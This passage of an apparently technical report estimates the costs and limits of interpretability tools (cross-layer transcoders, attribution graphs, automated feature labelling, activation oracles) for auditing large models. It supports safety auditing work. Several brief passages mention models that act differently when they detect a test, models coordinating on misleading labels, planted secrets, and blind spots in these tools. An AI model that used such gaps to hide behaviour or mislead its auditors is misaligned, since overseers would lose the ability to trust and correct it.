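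| CLT for DeepSeek-V3 | Compute (FLOP) | Share of pretraining | Cost at $1.60 per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million features, 16 billion tokens, ordinary code | 6.6 × 10²³ | 20% | $1.1 million |
| The same, sparse limit | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.7% | $35,000 |
| 100 million features, 50 billion tokens, ordinary code | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 210% | $11 million |
| The same, sparse limit | 2.3 × 10²³ | 7% | $360,000 |

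Thirty million features is only about 490,000 per layer. Training a CLT with the settings of the earlier SAE example (16 million features per layer and 40 billion tokens) would take about 16 times DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute with ordinary code.

Memory would be a serious problem too. The smaller CLT in the table would have 6.9 trillion parameters, ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Storing each weight with its two running averages takes 12 bytes, so the CLT would fill about 1,000 GPUs that have 80 gigabytes of memory each. It would also have to imitate the combined output of DeepSeek-V3's experts, and how well that would work is unknown because the open CLTs described here are all for models without experts.

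### How much sparse kernels save in practice

Sparse kernels help CLTs more than SAEs because nearly all of a CLT's parameters are in its decoders, where only the active features matter. Ameisen and colleagues did not use these kernels. One obstacle was that their training rule for JumpReLU also adjusts inactive features, although they thought these adjustments might not be important.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance measured the saving on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026). Each training step ran 2.9 times as fast, compared with a theoretical limit of 18 times by Anthropic's rule. Communication between GPUs may explain part of the gap, since a CLT needs far more of it than separate transcoders do. At the measured speedup, the smaller CLT for DeepSeek-V3 would still cost about $360,000, or 7% of the cost of pretraining.

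Their method also makes training more predictable. For each token, it keeps the 360 strongest features from all layers combined. With JumpReLU, researchers have to adjust the penalty until the right number of features is active, which can take several full runs. JumpReLU also left 41% of features dead in the ByteDance comparison, while the new method left 3%.

Google DeepMind trained CLTs only for the two smallest models in Gemma Scope 2, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. It used sparse kernels so that compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. It also started each CLT from transcoders trained on single layers, leaving out features that nearly duplicated earlier ones. This shortened training, but the CLTs still needed much more compute than single-layer tools.

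Smaller groups can use CLT-Forge, an open-source library from March 2026. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used it to train a CLT with about a million features on 300 million tokens from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The run took 17 hours on eight H100s, or about $270 at $2 per GPU-hour. The formula gives only 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about $59 at the price used here. If training on DeepSeek-V3 were equally inefficient, the smaller CLT would cost nearly $5 million with ordinary code, almost as much as pretraining. A well-equipped developer could probably do better, but the actual cost can be well above the FLOP estimate.

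Draye and colleagues also compressed their stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. Training a CLT requires both the input and the output of every MLP block, so DeepSeek-V3's activations for 16 billion tokens would fill 28 petabytes. As with SAEs, an outside auditor would probably find it cheaper to recompute the activations, at about $1,900 each time, than to store them.

### Building a graph for one prompt

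A CLT imitates the MLP blocks imperfectly, and small errors in early layers can grow in later ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct its errors separately for each prompt they study. They run the original model and record how strongly each token attends to the others, the factors that rescale activations inside the model, and the difference between each MLP output and the CLT's version of it. They then hold the attention and rescaling fixed and add the differences back as constants. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

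With those parts fixed, a feature's score before its threshold is a simple sum of contributions from earlier in the model. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is:

contribution(s→t) = activity of s × w(s→t)

The fixed attention carries forward the directions that s writes, and the weight w(s→t) measures how well they then match the direction that t reads. An attribution graph maps these contributions. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the likely next tokens and the CLT's errors.

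In a simple example from *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and found a path from Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to Austin. The model appears to work out the state before naming its capital.

The software finds every contribution to one target by running one backward pass from it, so a full graph needs a pass for every active feature. Anthropic's CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 235 active features per token. At the same rate, a 100-token prompt in DeepSeek-V3 would have 23,500 active features. Even if each pass went through the whole model, tracing them all would take at most about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and cost 28 cents.

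A prompt ten times as long has ten times as many active features, and each pass covers ten times as many tokens. The cost therefore grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length, from $28 for 1,000 tokens to $2,800 for 10,000. Memory becomes a problem sooner, because a table of every possible connection for 1,000 tokens would take about 220 gigabytes.

Auditors can avoid most of this by starting from the output and following only the most influential features. If they stopped after 10,000 features, tracing the 10,000-token prompt would cost about $12. Each graph explains the choice of a single token, so they also have to decide which tokens in a long answer to trace. Paying a researcher to read a graph will usually cost much more than computing it.

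The software that Hanna and colleagues released works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It keeps most of the transcoder weights on disk, so a GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory is enough for Gemma 2 2B.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so researchers remove the ones that hardly affect the output. They first ignore the signs of the contributions and rescale those entering each node to add up to 1. This gives a table of direct influences, A. To include influence that passes through other nodes, they add up paths of every length:

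B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. Suppose one feature supplies 60% of the input to a second feature, which supplies 50% of the output's input. The first feature's influence along that path is 30%. If it also supplies 10% of the output's input directly, its total influence is 40%.

The researchers rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for about 80% of the total influence. They then rank the remaining connections in a similar way and keep about 98% of their influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one connection in 500. The table shows how the graph for one prompt changed at different settings. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph still explains.

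| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then manually group features that have similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this, but no method worked for every case. Pruning and grouping make a graph readable, but an auditor looking for a small influence with serious consequences might want to keep much more of the graph.

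### How closely a CLT matches the model

The corrected copy always matches the model's output on its own prompt, so this doesn't show that the CLT is good. Ameisen and colleagues also tested their CLTs without the corrections. With their largest CLT for a small 18-layer research model, which had 10 million features, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher.

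Larger models seem harder to imitate. The CLT for the research model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for the Claude 3.5 Haiku CLT, even though the latter had three times as many features. Zhuo and colleagues report 27% for Qwen3-8B-Base, and around 40% in some middle layers. They left out tokens with extremely large activations, and most of these tokens were the first in their text.

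A graph is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing features and watching the effect. Hanna and colleagues reversed and amplified the Texas features from the Dallas prompt and strongly activated features for California. The model's most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

Such tests provide weaker evidence than they appear to. When researchers hold attention fixed, changing one feature is almost certain to have the predicted effect on the features it feeds directly, so the informative effects are those further along the chain. Researchers also often have to push features well beyond their normal range to change the model's answer.

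In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature. When they disturbed the original model and the corrected copy in the same way, the two changed in similar directions one layer later. The differences grew over several layers, though, and the sizes of the changes in the copy could be very wrong. An auditor can probably trust a short link in the graph more than a long chain of links.

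### What the graphs leave out

The most important omission is why attention moves information from one token to another. The graph shows what moved but treats attention as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature that marks tokens after "(b)", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers later found three features that seemed to mark correct answers, but they could only guess at how attention used them.

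They found many cases in which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless". The gap could matter a great deal in an audit. If a model behaves well because it detected a line in the prompt that suggests a test, the graph might show that information came from that line without showing why the model attended to it.

Explaining attention would add to the cost. How much one token attends to another depends on pairs of features, one from each token, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Later work has tried to explain attention by adding SAEs to the graphs, which requires training more dictionaries.

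Error nodes can also hide a mechanism. Anthropic's researchers studied a request for malware in which the letters of the important words were scrambled. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. CLTs probably do worst on strange text, and many attacks on models consist of such text.

The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model invents an answer, auditors may need to know what turned those features off. They can look for such features by comparing similar prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the made-up "Michael Batkin", but they first need to suspect that an inactive feature matters.

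### Shortcuts that the model does not take

Critics have raised the more basic objection that a CLT can reproduce a model's outputs while misrepresenting its steps. They built a tiny model that checks whether two inputs differ and whether two others also differ. One layer makes the two comparisons and the next combines the results. The CLT they trained on it was perfectly accurate but used no features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked like a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

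The training objective encourages this because it penalizes each active feature but adds little penalty when an active feature writes to more layers. Skipping an intermediate step can therefore result in a lower penalty than representing it.

The critics also found signs of this in real models. They studied how Gemma 2 2B completes a phrase from a common software licence with the word "sell". The graph built from separate transcoders for each layer showed the model combining general grammar with some memorised text, while the CLT's graph looked like pure memorisation. Nobody knows which account is right, and the critics acknowledge that the CLT's might be.

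One reader replied that unfaithful circuits matter only if they lead to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on such inputs. One of the critics welcomed the test but wanted a stricter standard, because two models could multiply numbers by different methods and agree on every input, and an explanation of one would still be wrong for the other. Another reader thought the licence example might show only that this CLT had missed a feature. The critic answered that this was the point, because the training objective rewards such omissions.

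The reader's practical standard is a sensible minimum for auditors, who need to predict what a model will do on prompts nobody has tried. But auditors sometimes also need to examine the intermediate steps, for example to check whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer. A CLT that skips those steps could mislead auditors even if its predictions are good.

It is unclear how common the problem is in large models. In GPT-2 small, the critics found more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. In Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues found that the number of active features peaked in layer 16 of 36, although an early layer had almost as many and the last had very few. This is evidence against everything collapsing into the first layer, but there could still be shorter jumps. The critics proposed adding a separate penalty for each layer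 a feature writes to, but a reader who had tried something similar saw little improvement in how features were spread across the layers.

### Per-layer transcoders and neurons

Auditors can avoid jumps across layers by training a separate transcoder for each MLP block. These per-layer transcoders have one decoder per feature, so the training formula for SAEs applies to them. Training them for DeepSeek-V3 with 30 million features and 16 billion tokens would take 1.3% of pretraining compute, or about $66,000 with ordinary code, which is a sixteenth of the cost of the CLT.

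The saving may shrink if auditors want graphs as good as those from a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs performed at least as well as per-layer transcoders for the same training cost, because they needed fewer features. On one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues still expect researchers to find interesting results with per-layer transcoders.

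Choosing the settings can take longer than the final training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 hours on Nvidia H200 GPUs. Training runs and comparisons of settings on a single layer of that model took about 300 hours, and tracing circuits took another 65. According to the paper's subtitle, many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", so it is unclear whether auditors need to train transcoders.

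In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits without training any transcoders. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The parents". For each of four versions of the task, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron affected the choice. They then kept the most influential neurons and set the others to their average activity. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly on new sentences.

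Earlier researchers had concluded that neuron circuits were much larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues attribute this to two choices in the earlier work. First, it measured the output of the MLP block, where the second grid of weights has already mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, it estimated influence with a noisy method that took ten backward passes in their setup, whereas their own method takes one. On DeepSeek-V3, estimating influences from 300 pairs of ten-token sentences would cost less than a cent of compute.

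Neurons also help an audit because they are part of the model. The graph therefore has no reconstruction errors, and auditors can follow the neurons through further training without updating a dictionary. But the method still holds attention fixed when it estimates influence, so it doesn't explain why attention moves information.

Choosing verbs is also much simpler than deceiving a user. Arora and colleagues did find neurons for intermediate steps in a task like the Dallas example, and changing them changed the answer. But a small circuit may still be hard to interpret. In Anthropic's tests, both kinds of transcoder produced much more interpretable features than neurons did, even when the researchers ignored weak neuron activity. Auditors who skip training transcoders may therefore have to spend more working out what each neuron does.

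## Labelling millions of features with language models

Neurons, SAEs and transcoders all leave auditors with a long list of numbered, unlabelled units. At three minutes per feature and $100 an hour, labelling the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet by hand would cost $170 million. Researchers therefore ask a language model to write the labels, which could cost as little as $7,000 for the same dictionary, although checking whether the labels are right costs much more than writing them.

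### From activating text to a tested description

The auditors first run ordinary text through the model and the SAE and record where each feature is active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used 10 million tokens. Running that much text through DeepSeek-V3 costs just over a dollar, but the sample is too small for rare features. In one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, 30% of the features were active at most 200 times in the sample, and half of those were never active.

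The rarest features in an SAE with 16 million features tend to be active about once in 16 million tokens. To find 40 examples of such a feature, auditors need about 640 million tokens. Running those tokens through DeepSeek-V3 and the encoders of 61 SAEs of this size would cost about $14,000, nearly all of it for the encoders.

Next, the auditors show examples to a language model and ask what they have in common. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues gave 40 excerpts to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. When they chose only the strongest activations, the descriptions were specific but often didn't fit the weaker ones. Examples from the whole range gave broader descriptions, some too vague to be useful. Each excerpt was only 32 tokens long, so the method probably gives poor descriptions of features that depend on a longer context. A feature that tracks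 whether a user seems to be a tester could be one of these.

The last step is to test whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a method called simulation scoring at OpenAI. A language model reads the description and a text, without seeing the real activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activity s and the actual activity a over all tokens:

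r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activity, and a score of 0 means they are no help.

Predicting a number for every token is expensive. Paulo and colleagues reasoned that an SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so a good description mainly has to identify when the feature is active at all. In their detection test, a model uses the description to judge whether the feature is active in each of several whole excerpts. A variant called fuzzing marks some tokens in each excerpt, and the model judges whether the feature is active on those tokens.

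### The price of a label

In July 2024, the non-profit research group EleutherAI estimated the cost of describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. EleutherAI's pipeline would cost $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or $1,300 (less than a tenth of a cent per feature) with Llama 3.1.

The total is low because EleutherAI's token counts for scoring cover only five examples per feature. Paulo and colleagues later priced a test with 100 examples. With Llama 70B, detection cost about $0.006 per feature and the slowest form of simulation cost $0.19. They put the cost of writing a description at $0.0002, so even detection costs about 30 times as much.

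Newer systems test and rewrite a description several times. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) starts with a description and writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It runs them through the model, scores the description on seven measures and revises it, for up to four rounds. On 26 features, using the small model GPT-4o mini, this cost $0.0061 per feature. A one-shot description cost $0.0002, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando calculate that the agent was 34 times as expensive.

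They also estimate a cost of $0.124 per feature with GPT-5.4, the most expensive model they considered. They projected this from list prices, but the same method gives less than a third of the measured cost for GPT-4o mini. If the estimate for GPT-5.4 is too low by the same factor, the actual cost would be about $0.41 per feature.

It isn't clear that the extra money buys better labels. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the original description was ranked against up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

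Some individual improvements look real. The one-shot label for one feature described expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the feature responded to informal French in such discussions. An auditor searching the original labels for "French" would have missed this feature.

### Labelling a whole dictionary

The table shows what labelling 34 million features and a billion features would cost at these prices. Auditors would get about a billion features from an SAE with 16 million features on each of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers.

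| Method | Cost per feature | 34 million features | 1 billion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods, as priced by EleutherAI | $0.13 | $4.5 million | $133 million |
| EleutherAI's pipeline, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.0057 | $190,000 | $5.7 million |
| EleutherAI's pipeline, Llama 3.1 | $0.0009 | $29,000 | $870,000 |
| One-shot description only, GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | $6,800 | $200,000 |
| Detection and fuzzing on 100 examples each, Llama 70B | $0.013 | $430,000 | $13 million |
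| Agent, GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | $210,000 | $6.1 million |
| Agent, GPT-5.4 (projected) | $0.124 | $4.2 million | $124 million |

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining cost about $5.3 million. One-shot labels for a billion features would cost 4% of that, while labels from the GPT-5.4 agent would cost 23 times that amount, or about 77 times if the projection is too low by the factor above. The agent also costs about as much per feature as the methods EleutherAI wanted to replace. Cheaper models have made one-shot labels almost free, but researchers can easily spend the savings on more thorough work.

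Dead features need no labels, so labelling Anthropic's dictionary, which has 12 million live features, would cost about a third of the figures in the table.

Time could be a tighter limit than money. The agent took almost three minutes per feature. A thousand copies working in parallel would need 69 days to label 34 million features, longer than DeepSeek took to pretrain the model. Ten thousand copies would need a week, if the provider allowed that many requests and the auditors had enough hardware to run the audited model for every copy.

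### Descriptions that are too broad

Suppose a feature is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". A language model might describe it as a feature for "stop". That description has good recall, because it covers every case where the feature is active, but poor precision, because it also covers phrases like "bus stop". EleutherAI uses this example to show that simulation scores can be too high, because a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation. Detection tests include texts on which the feature is inactive, but if researchers pick those texts at random, few will contain "stop", so the tests can miss the poor precision too.

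As with probes, false alarms matter more when a feature is rare. A description that matches 90% of the excerpts that activate a feature, and 1% of those that don't, scores 94.5% in a test that weights both groups equally. But if only 100 in a million excerpts of ordinary text activate the feature, more than 99% of the description's matches are wrong.

A stricter test is to have a model write new sentences from the description and see whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI tried this with 300 descriptions and found that, for a significant fraction, none of the sentences activated the feature. Some of these failures may be due to the model that wrote the sentences. Researchers can also take counterexamples from features that point in similar directions, which would catch more errors than random text.

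Another approach is to write descriptions in a structured language for patterns instead of free text, as *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) does. The resulting descriptions were about as accurate as free-text ones but shorter and more consistent, which should make a large set of labels easier to search.

Neurons are harder to describe than SAE features. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and according to OpenAI, the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident about. It also found that changing the neurons had little of the effect that the descriptions implied. Paulo and colleagues confirmed that descriptions of SAE features score significantly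 higher than descriptions of neurons.

### High scores for a model that has learned nothing

Even an accurate description may not reveal anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and on the models as they were before training. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

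In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random input vector every time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows the test can detect some kinds of nonsense.

The likely reason is that a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time. An SAE can learn a feature for "Tuesday" from these activations, and a language model can label it correctly. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of features for more abstract concepts.

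The labels in the random models described simple patterns in the text and may have been correct, but a high average score doesn't show whether a dictionary contains anything more. Auditors can count how many different tokens activate each feature, which costs almost nothing, and can train an SAE on a randomised copy of the model for comparison, which could double the training cost.

They can also test what a feature does. Paulo and colleagues strengthened features as a model wrote and checked whether a description of each one's effect matched the resulting text. Features that scored badly on fuzzing tended to do slightly better on this test, because some are easier to recognise from what they make the model write than from what activates them. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple pattern. An auditor would particularly want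 to understand features like this, but the standard pipeline tends to describe them badly.

### Scores that change from run to run

Auditors would like to use scores to decide which labels to trust. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores are stable enough for that. They used about 250 active features per experiment from SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the text collection, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the descriptions' wording, and compared the effects with that of switching to a different type of SAE.

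For all four scoring methods tested, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. With simulation scoring on Pythia, the random choice of examples alone explained 59% of the variation, while the type of SAE explained less than 7%. When researchers report that a new SAE has more interpretable features, the difference may therefore come only from which examples they happened to draw.

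Average scores were fairly stable, but scores for individual features weren't. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, and counted 0.75 or more as good. When they drew new examples, detection reached only 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. For three of the four methods, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as they would by chance.

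Auditors could average several runs. They would need about 14 runs on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach 0.75, according to the standard formula for the reliability of an average. Repeating the detection and fuzzing tests in the table 14 times for 34 million features would cost $6 million, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining cost.

Some of the variation may be legitimate, since a feature for programming terms should score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. But scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text, which differences in subject matter can't easily explain.

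### Scoring without reading the description

A scorer can also answer correctly without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions. The site cuts each activating example to a 17-token window, normally with the most active token in the middle. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. On 500 random GPT-2 features, the rule scored 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for language models that had read the descriptions and 0.5 for guessing.

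Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the site's code. If the marks on the inactive examples were in random positions instead, the rule's score would fall to 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically significant. A second rule only counts the marks, so their positions don't affect its score of 0.969.

OpenAI's data for simulation scoring has a similar weakness, because it lists first the texts that most strongly activate a neuron. Predicting activity on the first five texts and nowhere else gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations.

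This shows that a scorer could use the middle-token rule instead of the descriptions, but it doesn't show that language models do so. In the few stored examples where the rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely made the same mistake. Chen also tested a commercial model called Jev on passages cut at random points, so that the position of a token was no longer a clue. Jev's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the features' real activity when Chen gave it the correct descriptions, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019.

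As a simple control, any auditor could shuffle the descriptions among features and score them again. Doing this for every feature doubles the cost of scoring, but a few hundred features should be enough to show whether the scores depend on the descriptions.

### What people find when they check

The labels look somewhat better in human checks than in these studies. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted about 700 excerpts. Fuzzing scores agreed best with the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. This agreement is useful, but far too weak for the scores to replace a person's judgement of any one feature. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that fuzzing scores changed a lot when they merely reworded a description.

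People don't write much better labels than models do, at least by these measures. EleutherAI compared model-written descriptions of 350 features with one researcher's descriptions of 35 and found that they scored similarly. The sample was small, and a description that people find helpful may not be the one that scores best. In 2023, OpenAI had found GPT-4's descriptions worse than people's.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers typically inspect only about a hundred features by hand. At three minutes each, that costs about $500. If all 100 labels were right, the auditors could be 95% confident that no more than 3% of the dictionary's labels were wrong, but 3% of a 34-million-feature dictionary is about a million labels. A random sample of 100 would also be unlikely to include any of the few features that matter most for safety.

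Kim and colleagues try to extend each human judgement to more features. In their system, three models describe each feature, and an expert looks at where the descriptions and scores disagree. The expert decides whether the label is good, the label misses a spelling pattern, the label misses the context, or the feature itself is at fault. A classifier trained on these decisions then sorts the rest of the dictionary into the same categories. Three experts tried the system on 16,384 features. The approach assumes that features with similar profiles fail in similar ways, which might not hold for an unusual feature that matters to an audit.

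They also point to evidence that language models can coordinate to write misleading labels, so an auditor should probably not let the model being audited, or a closely related model, label the features.

### Labelling only what a suspicious transcript activates

Auditors who start from suspicious behaviour can avoid most of these costs. If a coding model leaves security holes, for example, they could compare 100 transcripts where the code has holes with 100 where it doesn't, and keep the 1,000 features whose activity differs most between the two sets. Running the agent on these features would cost about $6 with GPT-4o mini and between $124 and $410 with GPT-5.4. A specialist could then check every label for $5,000, though checking every label in a whole dictionary would be impossible.

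Short texts have few enough active features that the agent can label them all without a filter. The 100-token prompt used earlier to price an attribution graph has at most 23,500 active features, which the agent could label with the small model for about $140. A circuit for one simple behaviour can be much smaller, as Arora and colleagues found for verb choice.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando automated this kind of search. Their agent compares groups of prompts, finds features that are more active in one group, and has a language model discard the irrelevant ones. In a search for features of language families, it kept only 0.2 to 4% of the candidates. In another test, it found a direction related to explosives in a small Gemma model. Suppressing this direction made the model less likely to refuse a dangerous request about explosives, but the model still refused an unrelated illegal request and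 answered harmless questions normally. This is better evidence than a label alone because it shows the direction affects the model's behaviour.

However, the filter can discard important features. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tested a filter on 141 features from a model that predicts protein structures. The filter kept only features that also appeared in two other SAEs, which earlier researchers had trained from different random starting points. This cut the language-model cost per interpretable feature by a factor of 5.2, but it missed 8 of the 17 interpretable features, including four of the five that marked functional sites in proteins. A simpler filter, based on how consistently a feature responded to one amino acid, found 14 of the 17. The 5.2-fold saving also excludes the cost of training the extra SAEs, which Jedryszek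 and Crook think would probably have exceeded the amount saved.

Labelling from transcripts also can't reveal a problem that never shows up in them. With labels for the whole dictionary, auditors could search them for words such as "concealment" or "sabotage" before the model had done anything wrong. They could reuse the labels in later audits until they retrained the SAE.

EleutherAI suggested giving every feature a cheap label and using more expensive methods on the features that look relevant. For 34 million features, one-shot labels might cost $6,800, and having agents and a specialist examine 1,000 of the features might cost about $5,000. The weak point is that if the auditors choose those 1,000 by searching the cheap labels, the specialist will never see a dangerous feature whose label sounds harmless.

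## Using models trained to describe activations in words

Auditors can avoid labelling a dictionary by training a copy of the audited model to describe activations in ordinary English. For DeepSeek-V3, training would probably cost between $90 and $29,000, depending on the method and how efficiently the code runs such a large model. The single-layer SAE priced earlier would cost up to $88,000 before labelling. But the trained copy's descriptions are often wrong, and checking them can easily cost more than producing them.

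### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. To use such an oracle, auditors run a text through the audited model and save the activations of some of its tokens. They then write the oracle a prompt with one placeholder for each activation, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

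h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

This gives v the same length as h, so auditors can insert activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without adjusting anything.

The oracle starts as a copy of the audited model. Training adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Karvonen and colleagues used three kinds of examples, about a million in total, or 65 million tokens. In one kind, the oracle answers questions about an assistant's instructions, such as an order to talk like a pirate, given only activations from the conversation. In another, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In the largest group, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. These examples can be made from any text, without labels.

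Training a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to describe activations took 10 H100-hours, and training a Llama model with 70 billion took 90 H200-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $20 and $180, about four times the estimate from the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, at $1.60 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. Applying the same multiple to DeepSeek-V3 gives a training cost of about $90. If the cost depends on all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones, it would be about $1,700, or 0.03% of the model's pretraining cost. After training, a question and answer of 100 tokens would use about a thousandth of a cent of compute.

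The oracles did fairly well on planted secrets. In one test, each of 20 models hinted at a secret word but never used it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, models followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that needs no access to activations did better than the oracle. It has the model complete a user message that begins with words like "The secret is".

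Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on the original model and used it on the secret-keeping versions without further training. A developer could therefore pay for one oracle and use it on many versions of a model. But the original models didn't have the planted secrets, and auditors of a frontier model may not have a version they know is free of flaws. An oracle copied from a flawed model might not identify the flaw as unusual.

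### Descriptions without a question

Auditors also have to know what to ask an oracle. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each one from two copies of the audited model. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor R tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average squared error:

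L = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This is the SAE objective, with text in place of the features. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer by rewarding descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

Untrained verbalizers produced nonsense, so the team first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary texts. After this stage the NLAs explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. The objective doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

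For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, which costs about $1,150. Scaling that cost to DeepSeek-V3 gives about $1,600 if it grows with active parameters, or $29,000 if it grows with total parameters. Neither estimate includes the first stage of training. An NLA reads only one layer, so covering all 61 layers of DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $96,000 to $1.7 million, or 2 to 33% of the cost of pretraining. The paper gives no compute figures for its Claude versions. Variance explained grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further improvement of the same size costs several times as much as the last.

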